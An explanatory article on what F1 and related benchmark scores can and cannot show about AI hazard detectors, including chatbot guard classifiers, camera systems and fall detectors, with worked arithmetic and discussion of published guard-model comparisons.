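# Validity of F1 and related benchmark scores for safety-critical detection by AI systems

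## What detection scores measure and what they are used to claim

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a system finds the cases it should find without raising false alarms. Developers of AI systems that detect hazards often report their system's F1 score on a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with known correct answers. Buyers, regulators and safety engineers then have to decide what they can conclude from the score.

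Hazard detectors take different forms. A camera system may monitor a laboratory or warehouse for a chemical spill, a blocked exit or a person without eye protection. A guard classifier labels the messages going into or out of a chatbot as harmful or not, and the surrounding product uses that label to pass or block each message. The two are engineered very differently, but both give a yes or no for every case, so the same arithmetic applies to both.

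### Four counts and the scores built from them

Suppose a test for the camera system has 1,000 images, 100 of which show a hazard. The detector flags 125 images, of which 80 show a hazard and 45 are false alarms. These results fit in a small table, usually called a confusion matrix.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous cases | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
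| Safe cases | 45 false positives (FP) | 855 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

All the common scores come from these four counts:

- Recall is the share of hazardous cases that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 80 / 100 = 80%. The miss rate is the remaining 20%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of safe cases that it flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 45 / 900 = 5%. Specificity is the remaining 95%.
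- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hazardous: TP / (TP + FP) = 80 / 125 = 64%.
- Accuracy is the share of all cases that it gets right: (TP + TN) / 1,000 = 935 / 1,000 = 93.5%.
- F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 160 / 225 = 0.71.

Much confusion comes from mixing up the share of safe images that are flagged with the share of alarms that are false. The detector flags only 5% of safe images, but 36% of its alarms are false because safe images outnumber hazardous ones nine to one.

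F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). It is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. If 10% of the images in a test contain the target, a detector that flags every image has a recall of 100% and a precision of 10%. The ordinary average of those is 55%, while F1 is 18%.

### Why developers prefer F1 to accuracy

When hazards are rare, accuracy mostly reflects the safe cases. A camera system that never raised an alarm would miss every hazard but still classify 900 of the 1,000 images correctly. Its accuracy would be 90%, only 3.5 points below the working detector's, but its F1 would be zero. This is the usual argument for F1, and it is a good but limited one.

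F1 avoids this problem because its formula leaves out true negatives, but for the same reason F1 can't be used to work out how often the system will disturb people when nothing is wrong. If the test gains 9,000 images of an empty, well-lit floor and the detector passes them all correctly, accuracy rises from 93.5% to 99.35% and the false-positive rate falls from 5% to about 0.45%, but F1 stays at 0.71.

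F1 also does not distinguish a detector that misses hazards from one that raises false alarms. A more cautious detector might flag 80 images in the original test, 64 of them correctly. Its precision would be 80% and its recall 64%, the reverse of the first detector's, so its F1 would be the same 0.71. But it would miss 36 hazards, where the first missed 20. Few laboratories would consider the two equally good if a miss meant an unattended solvent spill.

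The formula makes more sense in information retrieval, the study of search systems, where it originated. C. J. van Rijsbergen set out a measure of search effectiveness in a 1974 paper and again in his 1979 textbook, and two long-running series of evaluation contests, MUC and TREC, made it popular. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces this history and notes that van Rijsbergen's own measure was E, which is one minus the score now in use. A person searching a library wants the relevant documents and doesn't care how many irrelevant ones the search correctly left out, so the score can ignore true negatives without omitting anything that matters to the searcher.

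Powers considers F1 "not unreasonable" where only one class matters, but unsuitable for most other purposes. Hazard detection falls between these two situations because the hazardous class matters most, but false alarms on safe cases use up staff attention or block legitimate users. Christen, Hand and Kirielle write in *A Review of the F-Measure* that the measure should match the objectives, since different measures can lead to very different choices of classifier.

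### Validity belongs to the claim

Michael Kane's account of validity, developed for educational testing, defines validation as evaluating how plausible the claims based on test scores are (*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, 2013). The evaluator first writes out the argument that leads from the test responses to the claim, including each inference and assumption, and then examines whether the argument is complete and its assumptions believable. On this account, the same F1 score can support one claim well and another hardly at all, so whether F1 is "valid" has no general answer. Kane adds that validating an interpretation of a score does not validate a use based on it, and that bad consequences can make a use unacceptable.

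*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) applies this account to machine learning. It treats a benchmark score as a measurement and requires stated conditions for any conclusion beyond it. The evaluator specifies the conclusion, lists the conditions, gathers evidence for and against them, and then narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow Kane's comparison of the argument to a bridge: one failed condition can defeat the inference even if the others hold. A rival school treats validity as a property of the measuring instrument itself, such as a causal link between the thing measured and the reading. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as complementary and choose Kane's because they are asking what one may infer from a score, which is also the question facing an assessor of a hazard detector.

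*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison of guard classifiers, uses average F1 as its headline score. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, published the comparison on 11 June 2026 in partnership with the chip maker NVIDIA, whose own Nemotron classifiers are among the systems compared. Artificial Analysis says that it conducted the analysis independently and that the article is not a full benchmark launch.

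Each classifier judged 7,232 user prompts from three public collections. WildGuardTest supplied 1,699, a mixture of synthetic and human-written text. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 real prompts from a public chatbot demonstration, roughly 7% of them toxic. XSTest supplied 450 handmade prompts, of which 200 were unsafe and 250 were safe but contained words that often appear in unsafe requests. A classifier that flagged nothing in ToxicChat would be about 93% accurate on it, so accuracy would have been a poor main metric.

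Artificial Analysis computed F1 on each dataset and averaged the three scores with equal weight to keep ToxicChat from dominating, so the 450 XSTest prompts count for as much as the 5,083 from ToxicChat. Powers objects to averages of this sort. Recall is a proportion of the hazardous cases and precision is a proportion of the flagged ones, but F1 divides the correctly flagged cases by the mean size of those two groups, which changes with the dataset and the detector. F1 also depends on prevalence, which differs greatly between ToxicChat and XSTest. The average probably does not describe performance on any real stream of messages.

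What such a number supports depends on which of three claims a reader draws from it.

### "Detector A beats detector B on this test"

Ranking one detector above another is the least demanding claim, but it still requires more than two scores. Both detectors must have been tested on the same cases with the same reference labels, and neither developer may have trained on those cases. The reader also needs to know exactly what was tested, including any instructions the model received. In the guard-classifier comparison, some models ran with their vendor's own prompt template, while others received a safety policy written by Artificial Analysis. The policy given to Google's ShieldGemma covered more than the four categories that Google advertises. The comparison therefore ranks models together with their instructions, and a different policy might change the ranking.

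Detection scores also vary by chance. If a detector finds 80 of 100 hazards, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 71% to 87%. Suppose detector A finds 80 of the 100 and detector B finds 75. Because both were tested on the same images, the useful evidence is in the images where they disagree. Say A caught 9 hazards that B missed, and B caught 4 that A missed. If the two were equally good, 13 disagreements would split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time, so a five-point lead in recall on 100 hazardous cases may be due to chance. When a leaderboard prints F1 to the third decimal place without intervals, readers may see a ranking that another sample of cases could easily reverse.

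### "The detector performs at this level on a stated population"

Anyone who extends a detection score from the tested cases to untested ones has to say which untested cases they mean. The description has to define a population specific enough to sample from, such as "daytime images from the fixed cameras in these four laboratories" rather than "laboratory hazards".

Freiesleben and Zezulka give sufficient conditions for the average error on a test to approximate the expected error on new cases from the same source. The test data must be independent of the model, the cases must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Their formula averages an error over individual cases, so it covers accuracy directly, and recall if one averages over the hazardous cases alone. F1 is a ratio of totals rather than an average over cases, and its value also depends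 on prevalence, the share of cases that are hazardous. To estimate F1 at a site from F1 on a test, one must therefore know the prevalence in both places, as well as the case mix within each class.

The best-known evidence on whether benchmark scores hold up on new data comes from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Recht and colleagues rebuilt it in 2019, following the original collection procedure as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, established models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the images were collected. If scores can drop that much on a deliberate copy of a benchmark, a hazard detector's benchmark score deserves at least as much suspicion when the detector is used in a particular building. The stable ranking gives some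 support to comparisons between detectors, but ImageNet results use measures other than F1, and a change in prevalence can reverse an F1 ranking.

A benchmark's labels reflect someone's definition of a hazard, and that definition has to fit the setting where the detector is used, just as the statistics do. Freiesleben and Zezulka ask whether the benchmark problem captures the task, whether the data represent its classes, and whether the metric reflects success at it. Answering these questions is largely a matter of argument, and a larger sample does not settle them. If the benchmark counts profanity as harmful and a chatbot's operator does not, the score measures performance on a different task from the operator's.

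### "The detector is reliable in service"

A claim about performance in service concerns how often the whole system, including the detector, fails per hazardous event or per month of operation. A recall of 80% on still images does not give the number of spills that go unnoticed in a year, which also depends on how often spills happen, how long each stays in view, whether the lens is clean, and whether anyone responds to the alarm. Users can also adapt to a guard classifier by rephrasing a blocked request and trying again. To support a claim about performance in service, an assessor needs observations from use or a close imitation of it, along with failure rates for the whole chain from hazard to response.

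The claim usually also supports a decision to install the system, or to withdraw a human check because the system is there. For this use, Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the decision rule must reflect the actual costs and benefits, be fair across subgroups, and have no harmful effects on the wider system. F1 does not include costs. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), which covers language models, similarly treats bringing in deployment base rates or a user's own valuation of errors as a new use of the results that needs its own evidence.

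In its model card for *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety*, one of the classifiers in the June comparison, NVIDIA calls for additional testing with data specific to the use before deployment. Artificial Analysis reports recall and specificity separately, and advises that for clinical tools, child safety and other high-stakes uses, recall on the harms in that domain matters more than aggregate F1.

### How often benchmark papers supply the evidence

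Benchmark papers, at least those for language models, often leave these gaps open. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly covering 2018 to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims made from it. Two reviewers independently coded a random 46 of the papers, with a mean agreement of 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are approximate.

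Of the papers reviewed, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. About 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely agreed definition.

Sampling was weaker. Only 17.1% used any random sampling of test items, which is the most direct way to support a claim about a population, and 7.0% used random sampling alone. Another 12.3% took their items solely from readily available datasets. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% compared their results with those from a more realistic setting.

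In the review, 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and the lack of these can weaken even the modest claim that one system beats another. The review covers academic benchmarks for language models, so its percentages can't be applied to camera benchmarks or companies' private tests. They do suggest that an assessor should check for an uncertainty interval and a sampling plan rather than assume that either exists.

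Bean and colleagues also had to rely on a detector, GPT-4o mini, to screen papers. They checked its screening against human labels on 50 articles and report an F1 of 84%. Screening was used only to exclude papers, so the error that matters is wrongly excluding a relevant one, and recall is the score that reflects this error. If relevant papers are the positive class, an F1 of 84% is compatible with any recall from about 72% to 100%. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may have introduced undetected false negatives.

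## Defining the hazards and what counts as one detection

A benchmark builder first lists the hazards the detector should find, defines the boundaries of each, and decides whether one case may contain several. The builder also chooses the unit to score, such as a single frame or a whole incident for a camera system, or a single message or a whole conversation for a guard classifier. Any of these decisions can change F1 substantially, even if the detector stays the same.

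### Where a hazard begins

For a camera, the main question in defining a hazard is whether it means a risky object or a violation in progress. An open solvent bottle on a bench is a risky object. Leaving it beside a hot plate that is on, with nobody watching, would violate most laboratories' rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 images show an open bottle, and 40 of those show this violation. A detector that flags every open bottle and nothing else has an F1 of 1.00 if the hazard is the open bottle. If the hazard is the violation, 60 of its 100 flags are false alarms and its F1 is 0.57.

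The object definition is easier to apply and gives earlier warning, but it produces alarms during routine work. The violation definition is closer to what a safety officer would act on, but a still image may not show whether the plate is hot or how long the chemist has been away. A builder who chooses the violation definition needs video or other sensor data, or must accept that the correct label for some images can't be determined.

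The same question arises for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools such as email or a command line. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on records of agents at work. Where a detector accepted a written criterion, they told it to judge only what the agent did, attempted, recommended or helped with. A malicious request did not make a record unsafe if the agent refused it. One of their test sets, ASSEBench, has both a strict and a lenient standard for ambiguous behaviour, so the same record can be hazardous under the strict standard and safe under the lenient one. Site rules also matter. Jiang and colleagues point out that an action that is fine in a personal workspace may need explicit approval on a shared system.

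The builder must also decide how to treat a case with several hazards, such as an image of a spill in front of a blocked exit. Suppose 80 images contain one hazard and 20 contain two, for a total of 120 hazards. A detector that flags all 100 images but identifies only one hazard in each has a recall of 100% per image and 83% per hazard. Per-image recall may be good enough if a person checks the area after every alarm. But if the alarm goes straight to a cleaning crew as "spill", the exit may stay blocked.

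### Two hazard lists for chatbots

Builders of guard classifiers have no agreed list of hazards. AILuminate, a benchmark from the non-profit industry association MLCommons, tests how well chatbots resist prompts inviting dangerous, illegal or undesirable answers. It has 12 hazard categories, and an automated evaluator marks each response as violating or nonviolating against them (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Aegis 2.0 is a collection of 34,248 samples that NVIDIA built for training and testing guard classifiers. It has 12 core categories, an "Other" category and nine finer ones drawn from annotators' notes on cases that fitted nowhere else (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025).

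The two lists differ, even though Shaona Ghosh of NVIDIA is the first author of both papers and the Aegis 2.0 list drew on an earlier MLCommons benchmark. The table pairs categories by name, so the detailed rules may differ even within a pair. An asterisk marks the finer Aegis 2.0 categories.

| AILuminate | Nearest categories in Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Violence; Threat; Criminal Planning/Confessions |
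| Nonviolent crimes | Criminal Planning/Confessions; Controlled/Regulated Substances; Illegal Activity\*; Fraud/Deception\*; Malware\* |
| Sex-related crimes | Sexual; Criminal Planning/Confessions |
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual Minor |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Guns/Illegal Weapons, in part |
| Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and Self Harm |
| Intellectual property | Copyright/Trademark/Plagiarism\* |
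| Privacy | PII/Privacy |
| Defamation | No category of that name |
| Hate | Hate/Identity Hate |
| Sexual content | Sexual |
| Specialized advice (election, financial, health, legal) | Unauthorized Advice\* |
| No category of that name | Profanity; Harassment; Immoral/Unethical\*; Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy\*; Manipulation\*; High Risk Government Decision Making\* |

An annotator using the Aegis 2.0 list can label the message "This fucking printer has eaten my thesis again, how do I clear a jam?" as Profanity, which makes it hazardous. An annotator using the AILuminate list would mark it as safe because no category covers it.

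A classifier's F1 score can change considerably when two lists of hazards disagree about a few messages. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful under both lists, and another 50 merely contain swearing, which only one list counts as a hazard. A guard classifier flags 90 of the 100 harmful messages, none of the 50 with swearing and 10 of the remaining 850. Its F1 is 0.90 if swearing is safe and 0.72 if swearing is a hazard.

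Aegis 2.0 also has a "Needs Caution" label for ambiguous cases. F1 is calculated from yes-or-no labels, so evaluators have to count these cases as hazardous, count them as safe or leave them out. Ghosh and colleagues present this as useful flexibility, since one operator can block such messages and another can let them through. But two evaluators who handle these cases differently can publish different F1 scores from the same labels and the same detector.

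### How much scores vary between categories

*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), also called Poly-Guard, is a test set large enough to compare many categories. An automated agent collected more than 150 safety policies from platforms, companies, professional bodies and regulators in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, helped condense them into more than 400 risk categories and 1,000 specific rules. For each rule, language models with little safety training wrote messages that broke it, along with harmless counterparts on the same topic. The set contains more than 100,000 cases, roughly half of them hazardous.

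Kang and colleagues tested 19 guard classifiers, and the standard deviation of F1 across categories was generally above 10 percentage points. On cases based on Instagram's rules, the classifiers' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Unequal prevalence probably does not explain this gap, because each hazardous case is paired with a safe one. The identity misrepresentation cases may be harder. Some vendors also did not design their classifiers to cover that category. ShieldGemma, for example, targets four other types of harm.

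A rising average can hide a decline in one category. The average F1 of Meta's guard classifier, Llama Guard, over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 for version 1 to 0.605 for version 4. F1 for misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692, but F1 for hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4. On these scores, a platform concerned mainly with hate speech would have had little reason to upgrade from version 3 to version 4.

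The GuardSet-X results also indicate how much the treatment of ambiguous cases matters. NVIDIA's original Aegis guard comes in a "defensive" version, which treats "Needs Caution" as unsafe, and a "permissive" version, which treats it as safe. On the finance cases, the defensive version had a recall of 60.9% and an F1 of 0.754, compared with 32.0% and 0.482 for the permissive version.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) compared guards outside the scope their vendors describe. It took 198 to 200 items, about half of them hazardous, from each of seven published benchmarks and reduced every label to "flag" or "do not flag". The criteria for flagging differ considerably between benchmarks. BeaverTails flags any of 14 kinds of harm in a prompt and its response, Ethics flags immoral actions, and ToxiGen flags statements about a social group that people rated at least 4 out of 5 for toxicity.

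Hu ran four guard classifiers and six general-purpose language models on the same items. The figures below are averages over six benchmarks. Hu left the Ethics benchmark out of this comparison, reasoning that content-safety guards do not aim to judge morality.

| System | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
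| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Six general-purpose models (mean) | 18.2% | 32.9% |

ShieldGemma missed most of the harms in BeaverTails, and Hu connects this with the model's policy, which covers four harms. Narrow coverage probably explains only part of the miss rate, because ShieldGemma also raised the fewest false alarms, as one would expect from a detector that flags sparingly in every category. The lower miss rates of WildGuard and Aegis may understate how much they miss on other data, because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks of the same names. An assessor who sees a poor overall score should still compare the benchmark's hazard list with the vendor's before concluding that the detector works badly. Hazards missing from the vendor's list matter if the buyer needs them covered, even if the detector works well on the rest.

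Hu also tested the conversion of the seven definitions into one by having two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks using Hu's flagging policy. On five benchmarks, both models' chance-corrected agreement with the converted labels was at least 0.84 out of 1. On Aegis it was only 0.68 and 0.61, although the models agreed with each other at 0.91. Aegis's threshold for flagging may therefore differ from that of Hu's policy, but 25 items are too few to be sure.

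### Pooled scores and category averages

When recall differs between hazard categories, overall recall depends on how the evaluator combines them. Suppose a test contains 900 cases of a common hazard and 100 cases of a rare one, and the detector's recall is 0.95 on the common hazard and 0.40 on the rare one. Pooling the cases gives an overall recall of (855 + 40) / 1,000 = 0.895. Averaging the two recalls gives (0.95 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.675.

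Pooled recall suits a site where one hazard is nine times as common as the other and every miss does equal harm. The category average suits a site where the two are equally common, or where missing the rare one does nine times as much harm. Raising recall on the rare hazard from 0.40 to 0.60 adds 0.02 to the pooled figure and 0.10 to the average, so a developer who optimises the pooled figure has little incentive to work on the rare hazard.

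Category averages can give small samples too much weight. If the detector finds 40 of 100 rare hazards, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 31% to 50%. If it finds 4 of 10, the interval widens to about 17% to 69%, but that recall still counts for half of the average. It is safest to publish the recall and number of cases for each category, so that readers can weight the categories to match their own site.

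Differences in prevalence also complicate averaging F1 scores. Jiang and colleagues tested their own detector, RePolicy, and 19 outside systems on 7,369 agent records from six benchmarks. Each benchmark has between 289 and 2,653 records, of which 50% to 100% are unsafe. The "Overall" score is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so one record in the smallest benchmark, OpenAgentSafety, has about nine times the weight of one in the largest, AgentHazard. Jiang and colleagues weighted the benchmarks equally to keep AgentHazard, which contains 49% of all the unsafe records, from dominating the score.

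Weighting the benchmarks equally does not remove the effect of their different unsafe rates. AgentHazard has no safe records, so a program that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on it. Based on the published class sizes, the same program would score 79.1 out of 100 on OpenAgentSafety, where RePolicy scored 62.8 and no outside system did better. Its average across all six benchmarks would be 79.8, higher than the averages of 16 of the 19 outside systems, including every specialised guard. Unlike this program, those guards let safe records through, but F1 does not count safe records that are correctly left unflagged.

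RePolicy's "Overall" score was 88.15, well above that baseline and 3.98 points ahead of the best outside system, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without AgentHazard, the all-unsafe benchmark, RePolicy would still rank first with an average of 85.9, but the runner-up would be GPT-5.4 at 82.3. Jiang and colleagues note that AgentHazard cannot measure false alarms and that the mixed benchmarks give a broader test.

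### Whether one total measures one thing

A total score is easiest to interpret when every category reflects the same underlying ability, because a system that does well on one category will then tend to do well on the others. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, tested whether this is true of HarmBench, a set of prompts for checking whether language models refuse harmful requests. HarmBench evaluates chatbots rather than detectors, but its total also combines successes and failures across different kinds of harm.

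The data came from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and covered 81 models and 398 HarmBench prompts. HELM Safety has three other data sets that might measure refusal, but the models passed 92% to 94% of the items in those sets on average, which left too little variation to analyse.

Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that separates the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the question. In a common form of it, the probability that a model passes a prompt is

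1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. If HarmBench measures one thing, one θ per model should be enough to predict its results. The rival version gave each model three abilities: one for 199 direct requests, one for 99 requests set in a longer context, and one for 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues fitted each version to 80% of the results and predicted the other 20%, repeating this with five different splits.

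Using three abilities gave better predictions than using one in every split. Log-loss, which is lower when the predicted probabilities are closer to what happened, was 0.258 with three abilities and 0.322 for the best version with one. This means the three-ability version gave the actual result a typical probability of about 77%, compared with 72% for the single-ability version.

Copyright was the most distinct category. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.785 with ability on contextual ones, while copyright correlated with the two at 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising a dangerous request. But copyright does not fully explain the differences between request types, because separating direct from contextual requests still improved log-loss from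 0.293 to 0.278 after the copyright prompts were removed.

The mixture can also mislead people who compare developers. When Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models of equal overall ability, the two groups still differed on 13 prompts. When they matched the models on ability within each of the three prompt types, only one such prompt remained. This fits the idea that the total mixed different abilities, but it does not rule out real differences between the developers, because the narrower ability estimates come from the same prompts under test and may hide such differences. The 81 models are also a convenience sample, many of them closely related, and two language models judged the responses.

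A total that mixes several abilities can still be useful, much as a price index is useful without tracking any one price, but it can't support a claim about a particular hazard. A builder with results from only a few detectors can't fit models like these, but can check whether the detectors rank in the same order in every category. If the order changes, buyers need the category scores to choose a detector.

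### Frames, messages and events

In text, the choice of unit can reverse a label. The Aegis 2.0 annotators gave each dialogue one label. If a user asks for something harmful and the chatbot refuses, the dialogue is unsafe but the response is safe. A guard model that screens only responses should pass that response, but a benchmark that used the dialogue label would count this as an error. For dialogues that people had marked unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models vote on whether each response was safe.

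The unit also determines how much evidence the detector gets. Kang and colleagues compared conversations with single statements and instructions, leaving out five guards that performed too poorly to be informative. Of the remaining 14 guards, 12 had a higher F1 on conversations in the code-generation domain and 13 did in cybersecurity. The agent records in AgentHazard consist of steps that can look acceptable individually but cause harm together, so only a label on the whole record makes sense.

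Evaluators of video detectors must choose whether to count frames or events. For example, ten hours of video at one frame per second contains 36,000 frames. Suppose the video shows a single 60-second hazard, and the detector flags 30 of the 60 hazard frames and 10 safe frames. Counting by frame gives 30 true positives, 30 false negatives and 10 false positives, so F1 is 60 / 100 = 0.60.

Event counting instead treats the hazard as found if the detector flags at least one of its frames, and counts each unbroken run of false flags as one false positive. If the 10 false flags form a single burst, there is one true positive and one false positive, and F1 is 2 / 3 = 0.67. If they are scattered through the day, there are ten false positives and F1 is 2 / 12 = 0.17. Frame F1 is 0.60 in both cases, even though staff would notice the difference between one interruption and ten.

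Event scores depend on rules that the builder should set before seeing any results. If a detection requires flags on more than half of a hazard's frames, this detector missed the hazard and its event F1 is zero. The builder also has to set how long a gap between two runs of flags can be before they count as two alarms. Delay needs its own measure, because neither F1 score would be lower if the 30 flagged hazard frames were the last 30 and the alarm came half a minute late.

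Counting events also shows how small a test can be. The 60 hazard frames all show the same incident in the same place, so they are far from 60 independent trials. For most purposes, a benchmark with thousands of hazard frames from a dozen incidents has only a dozen hazardous cases.

### Point adjustment and its replacements

Research on time-series anomaly detection, which looks for faults in streams such as server or sensor readings, produced a hybrid of the two ways of counting, called point adjustment. If the detector flags at least one point in a truly anomalous stretch of time, the evaluator counts every point in that stretch as correctly flagged, then computes F1 point by point as usual. The reasoning is that one alarm is enough to alert an operator.

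In the video example, point adjustment raises the number of true positives from 30 to 60 and leaves the 10 false positives unchanged, so F1 rises from 0.60 to 120 / 130 = 0.92. The adjusted score would be the same even if the detector had flagged only one of the 60 hazard frames.

| Scoring rule | False flags in one burst | False flags scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Frame F1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Event F1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
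| Frame F1 with point adjustment | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Long anomalies make the inflation much worse. In a series of 10,000 points with two anomalous stretches of 500 points each, a program that flags 1% of points at random will flag about 10 anomalous points and 90 normal ones, for an ordinary F1 of about 0.02. But each stretch has a more than 99% chance of containing at least one flag, and point adjustment then counts every point in that stretch as detected. If both stretches contain a flag, all 1,000 anomalous points count as detected and F1 rises to 2,000 / 2,090, or about 0.96.

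*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that, under point adjustment, randomly generated anomaly scores reached F1 values as good as those of the leading published methods. High F1 values in that literature were therefore poor evidence that a method detected anything.

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts a stretch only if the detector flagged more than K% of its points. With K at 20, the random program's score falls back to 0.02, while the video detector, which flagged half of its hazard, still scores 0.92. Because the result depends on K, they also suggested reporting performance across all values of K.

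No single measure has become standard since. Liu and Paparrizos compared candidate measures in *The Elephant in the Room* (2024) and recommended VUS-PR, which averages precision and recall over many thresholds and allows for small errors in where an anomaly starts and ends. VUS-PR is useful for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold. For an installed camera with a fixed threshold, event recall, false alarms per day and time to first alarm are easier to act on.

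## Collecting test cases: real, staged and generated

A benchmark needs examples of each hazard its builder has defined, but real ones are usually scarce. A laboratory may have one serious spill in several years, and its owner may refuse to release footage that shows staff. Some hazards, such as solvent fires, are too dangerous to create for a test. Builders therefore stage hazards, simulate them or have an AI model generate them. These methods differ in which hazards they produce and how easy those hazards are to detect, so the choice of method affects F1.

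### Where hazardous cases come from

| Source | What the builder controls | What it tends to distort |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records, such as footage and reported messages | Only which records to include | Hazards that nobody noticed or reported are missing |
| Staged scenes | Timing, position, camera and label | Harmless substitutes replace dangerous materials, and actors behave deliberately |
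| Simulation, in which software renders a 3D scene | Every object, light and camera angle | Clutter and materials are limited to what the modeller built |
| Image and video generators | The hazard and setting, through a written prompt | Hazards may be large and central, and some details physically impossible |
| Text written by language models | Topic, language and the rule broken | Style is uniform, and harmful intent is often stated openly |

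The effects of staging are well documented for fall detectors, which use wearable motion sensors to raise an alarm when an older person falls. About 30% of people over 65 living in the community fall each year, according to *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, so a study would have to monitor 100 of them for a year to record falls by about 30. Most developers have instead asked volunteers to fall on purpose. *Analysis of Android Device-Based Solutions for Fall Detection* describes the usual test as one to eight young, healthy adults falling onto a pad, and notes that real falls are faster and jerkier.

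In *Evaluation of Inertial Sensor-Based Pre-Impact Fall Detection Algorithms Using Public Dataset*, two algorithms detected every fall staged by ten subjects without a false alarm, although the paper warns that they might not suit older people. *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls* (Bagalà, Becker and colleagues, 2012) retested published algorithms on real falls, and the best one had a recall of 83% and a specificity of 97%. The two papers tested different algorithms, so the gap between their results does not measure the effect of staging alone. But *Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* (Broadley, Klenk and colleagues, 2018) concludes that detectors perform poorly on real data because simulated falls do not cover the range of real ones.

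Careful staging can narrow the gap. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* describes a detector trained on recordings of staged falls that reproduced the most common circumstances of real falls among older adults. The detector caught 8 of 10 real falls with a specificity of 99.9%. With only ten falls, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 49% to 94%. The detector raised 0.05 to 0.15 false alarms an hour, or roughly one to four per day of continuous wear.

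Someone who builds test cases in simulation knows exactly where every object is, and can add camera shake or missed focus in chosen proportions. *RealityBench* (Perrault, Takiar and colleagues, 2026) used 3D graphics software to render eleven scenes from solar installation and vehicle repair, then tested vision-language models on questions about the images. Some of the questions, such as whether a wire touches the roof, resemble hazard detection.

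Perrault and colleagues tested three of their questions on real photographs as well as rendered images. These questions asked models to read a tape measure, name the visible side of a car and rate the severity of damage. Across 22 models, the rank correlation between rendered and real scores was 0.63 to 0.79, where 1 means an identical order. This supports using simulation to shortlist models, although models with similar scores could still swap places and none of the three questions was about a hazard.

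### Case mix and its arithmetic

A benchmark can match a site's hazard types and prevalence and still give a misleading score if its hazards are easier to see. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 on obvious hazards and 0.50 on subtle ones. On a benchmark where 90% of the hazards are obvious, its recall is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.905.

At a site where 40% of the hazards are obvious, its recall is

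0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.68.

The miss rate more than triples, from 9.5% on the benchmark to 32% at the site, although the detector is equally good at detecting each kind of hazard in both. If the benchmark and the site each have 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 safe cases, and the detector raises 50 false alarms in each, its F1 falls from 0.93 to 0.79.

The mix of safe cases also affects the false-positive rate. A spill detector might flag 1% of dry floors and 20% of shiny, freshly mopped floors. Its false-positive rate is then 2.9% if one in ten safe images shows a mopped floor, and 10.5% if half do.

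As with hazard categories, an assessor can reweight separate recall figures for obvious and subtle hazards to match the site, but the benchmark may have too few subtle cases for a precise estimate. If 90% of 200 hazardous cases are obvious, only 20 are subtle, and a system that detects 10 of those has a 95% confidence interval for subtle-hazard recall of about 30% to 70%. Even if the recall for obvious hazards and the site's mix of hazards are known exactly, the estimated recall at the site could be anywhere from 56% to 80%.

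The other limit is that the assessor needs to know the site's case mix. Incident records overstate the share of obvious hazards, because people are more likely to notice and report them. Having inspectors examine a random sample of ordinary footage gives a better estimate, though they may need a lot of it to find enough hazards.

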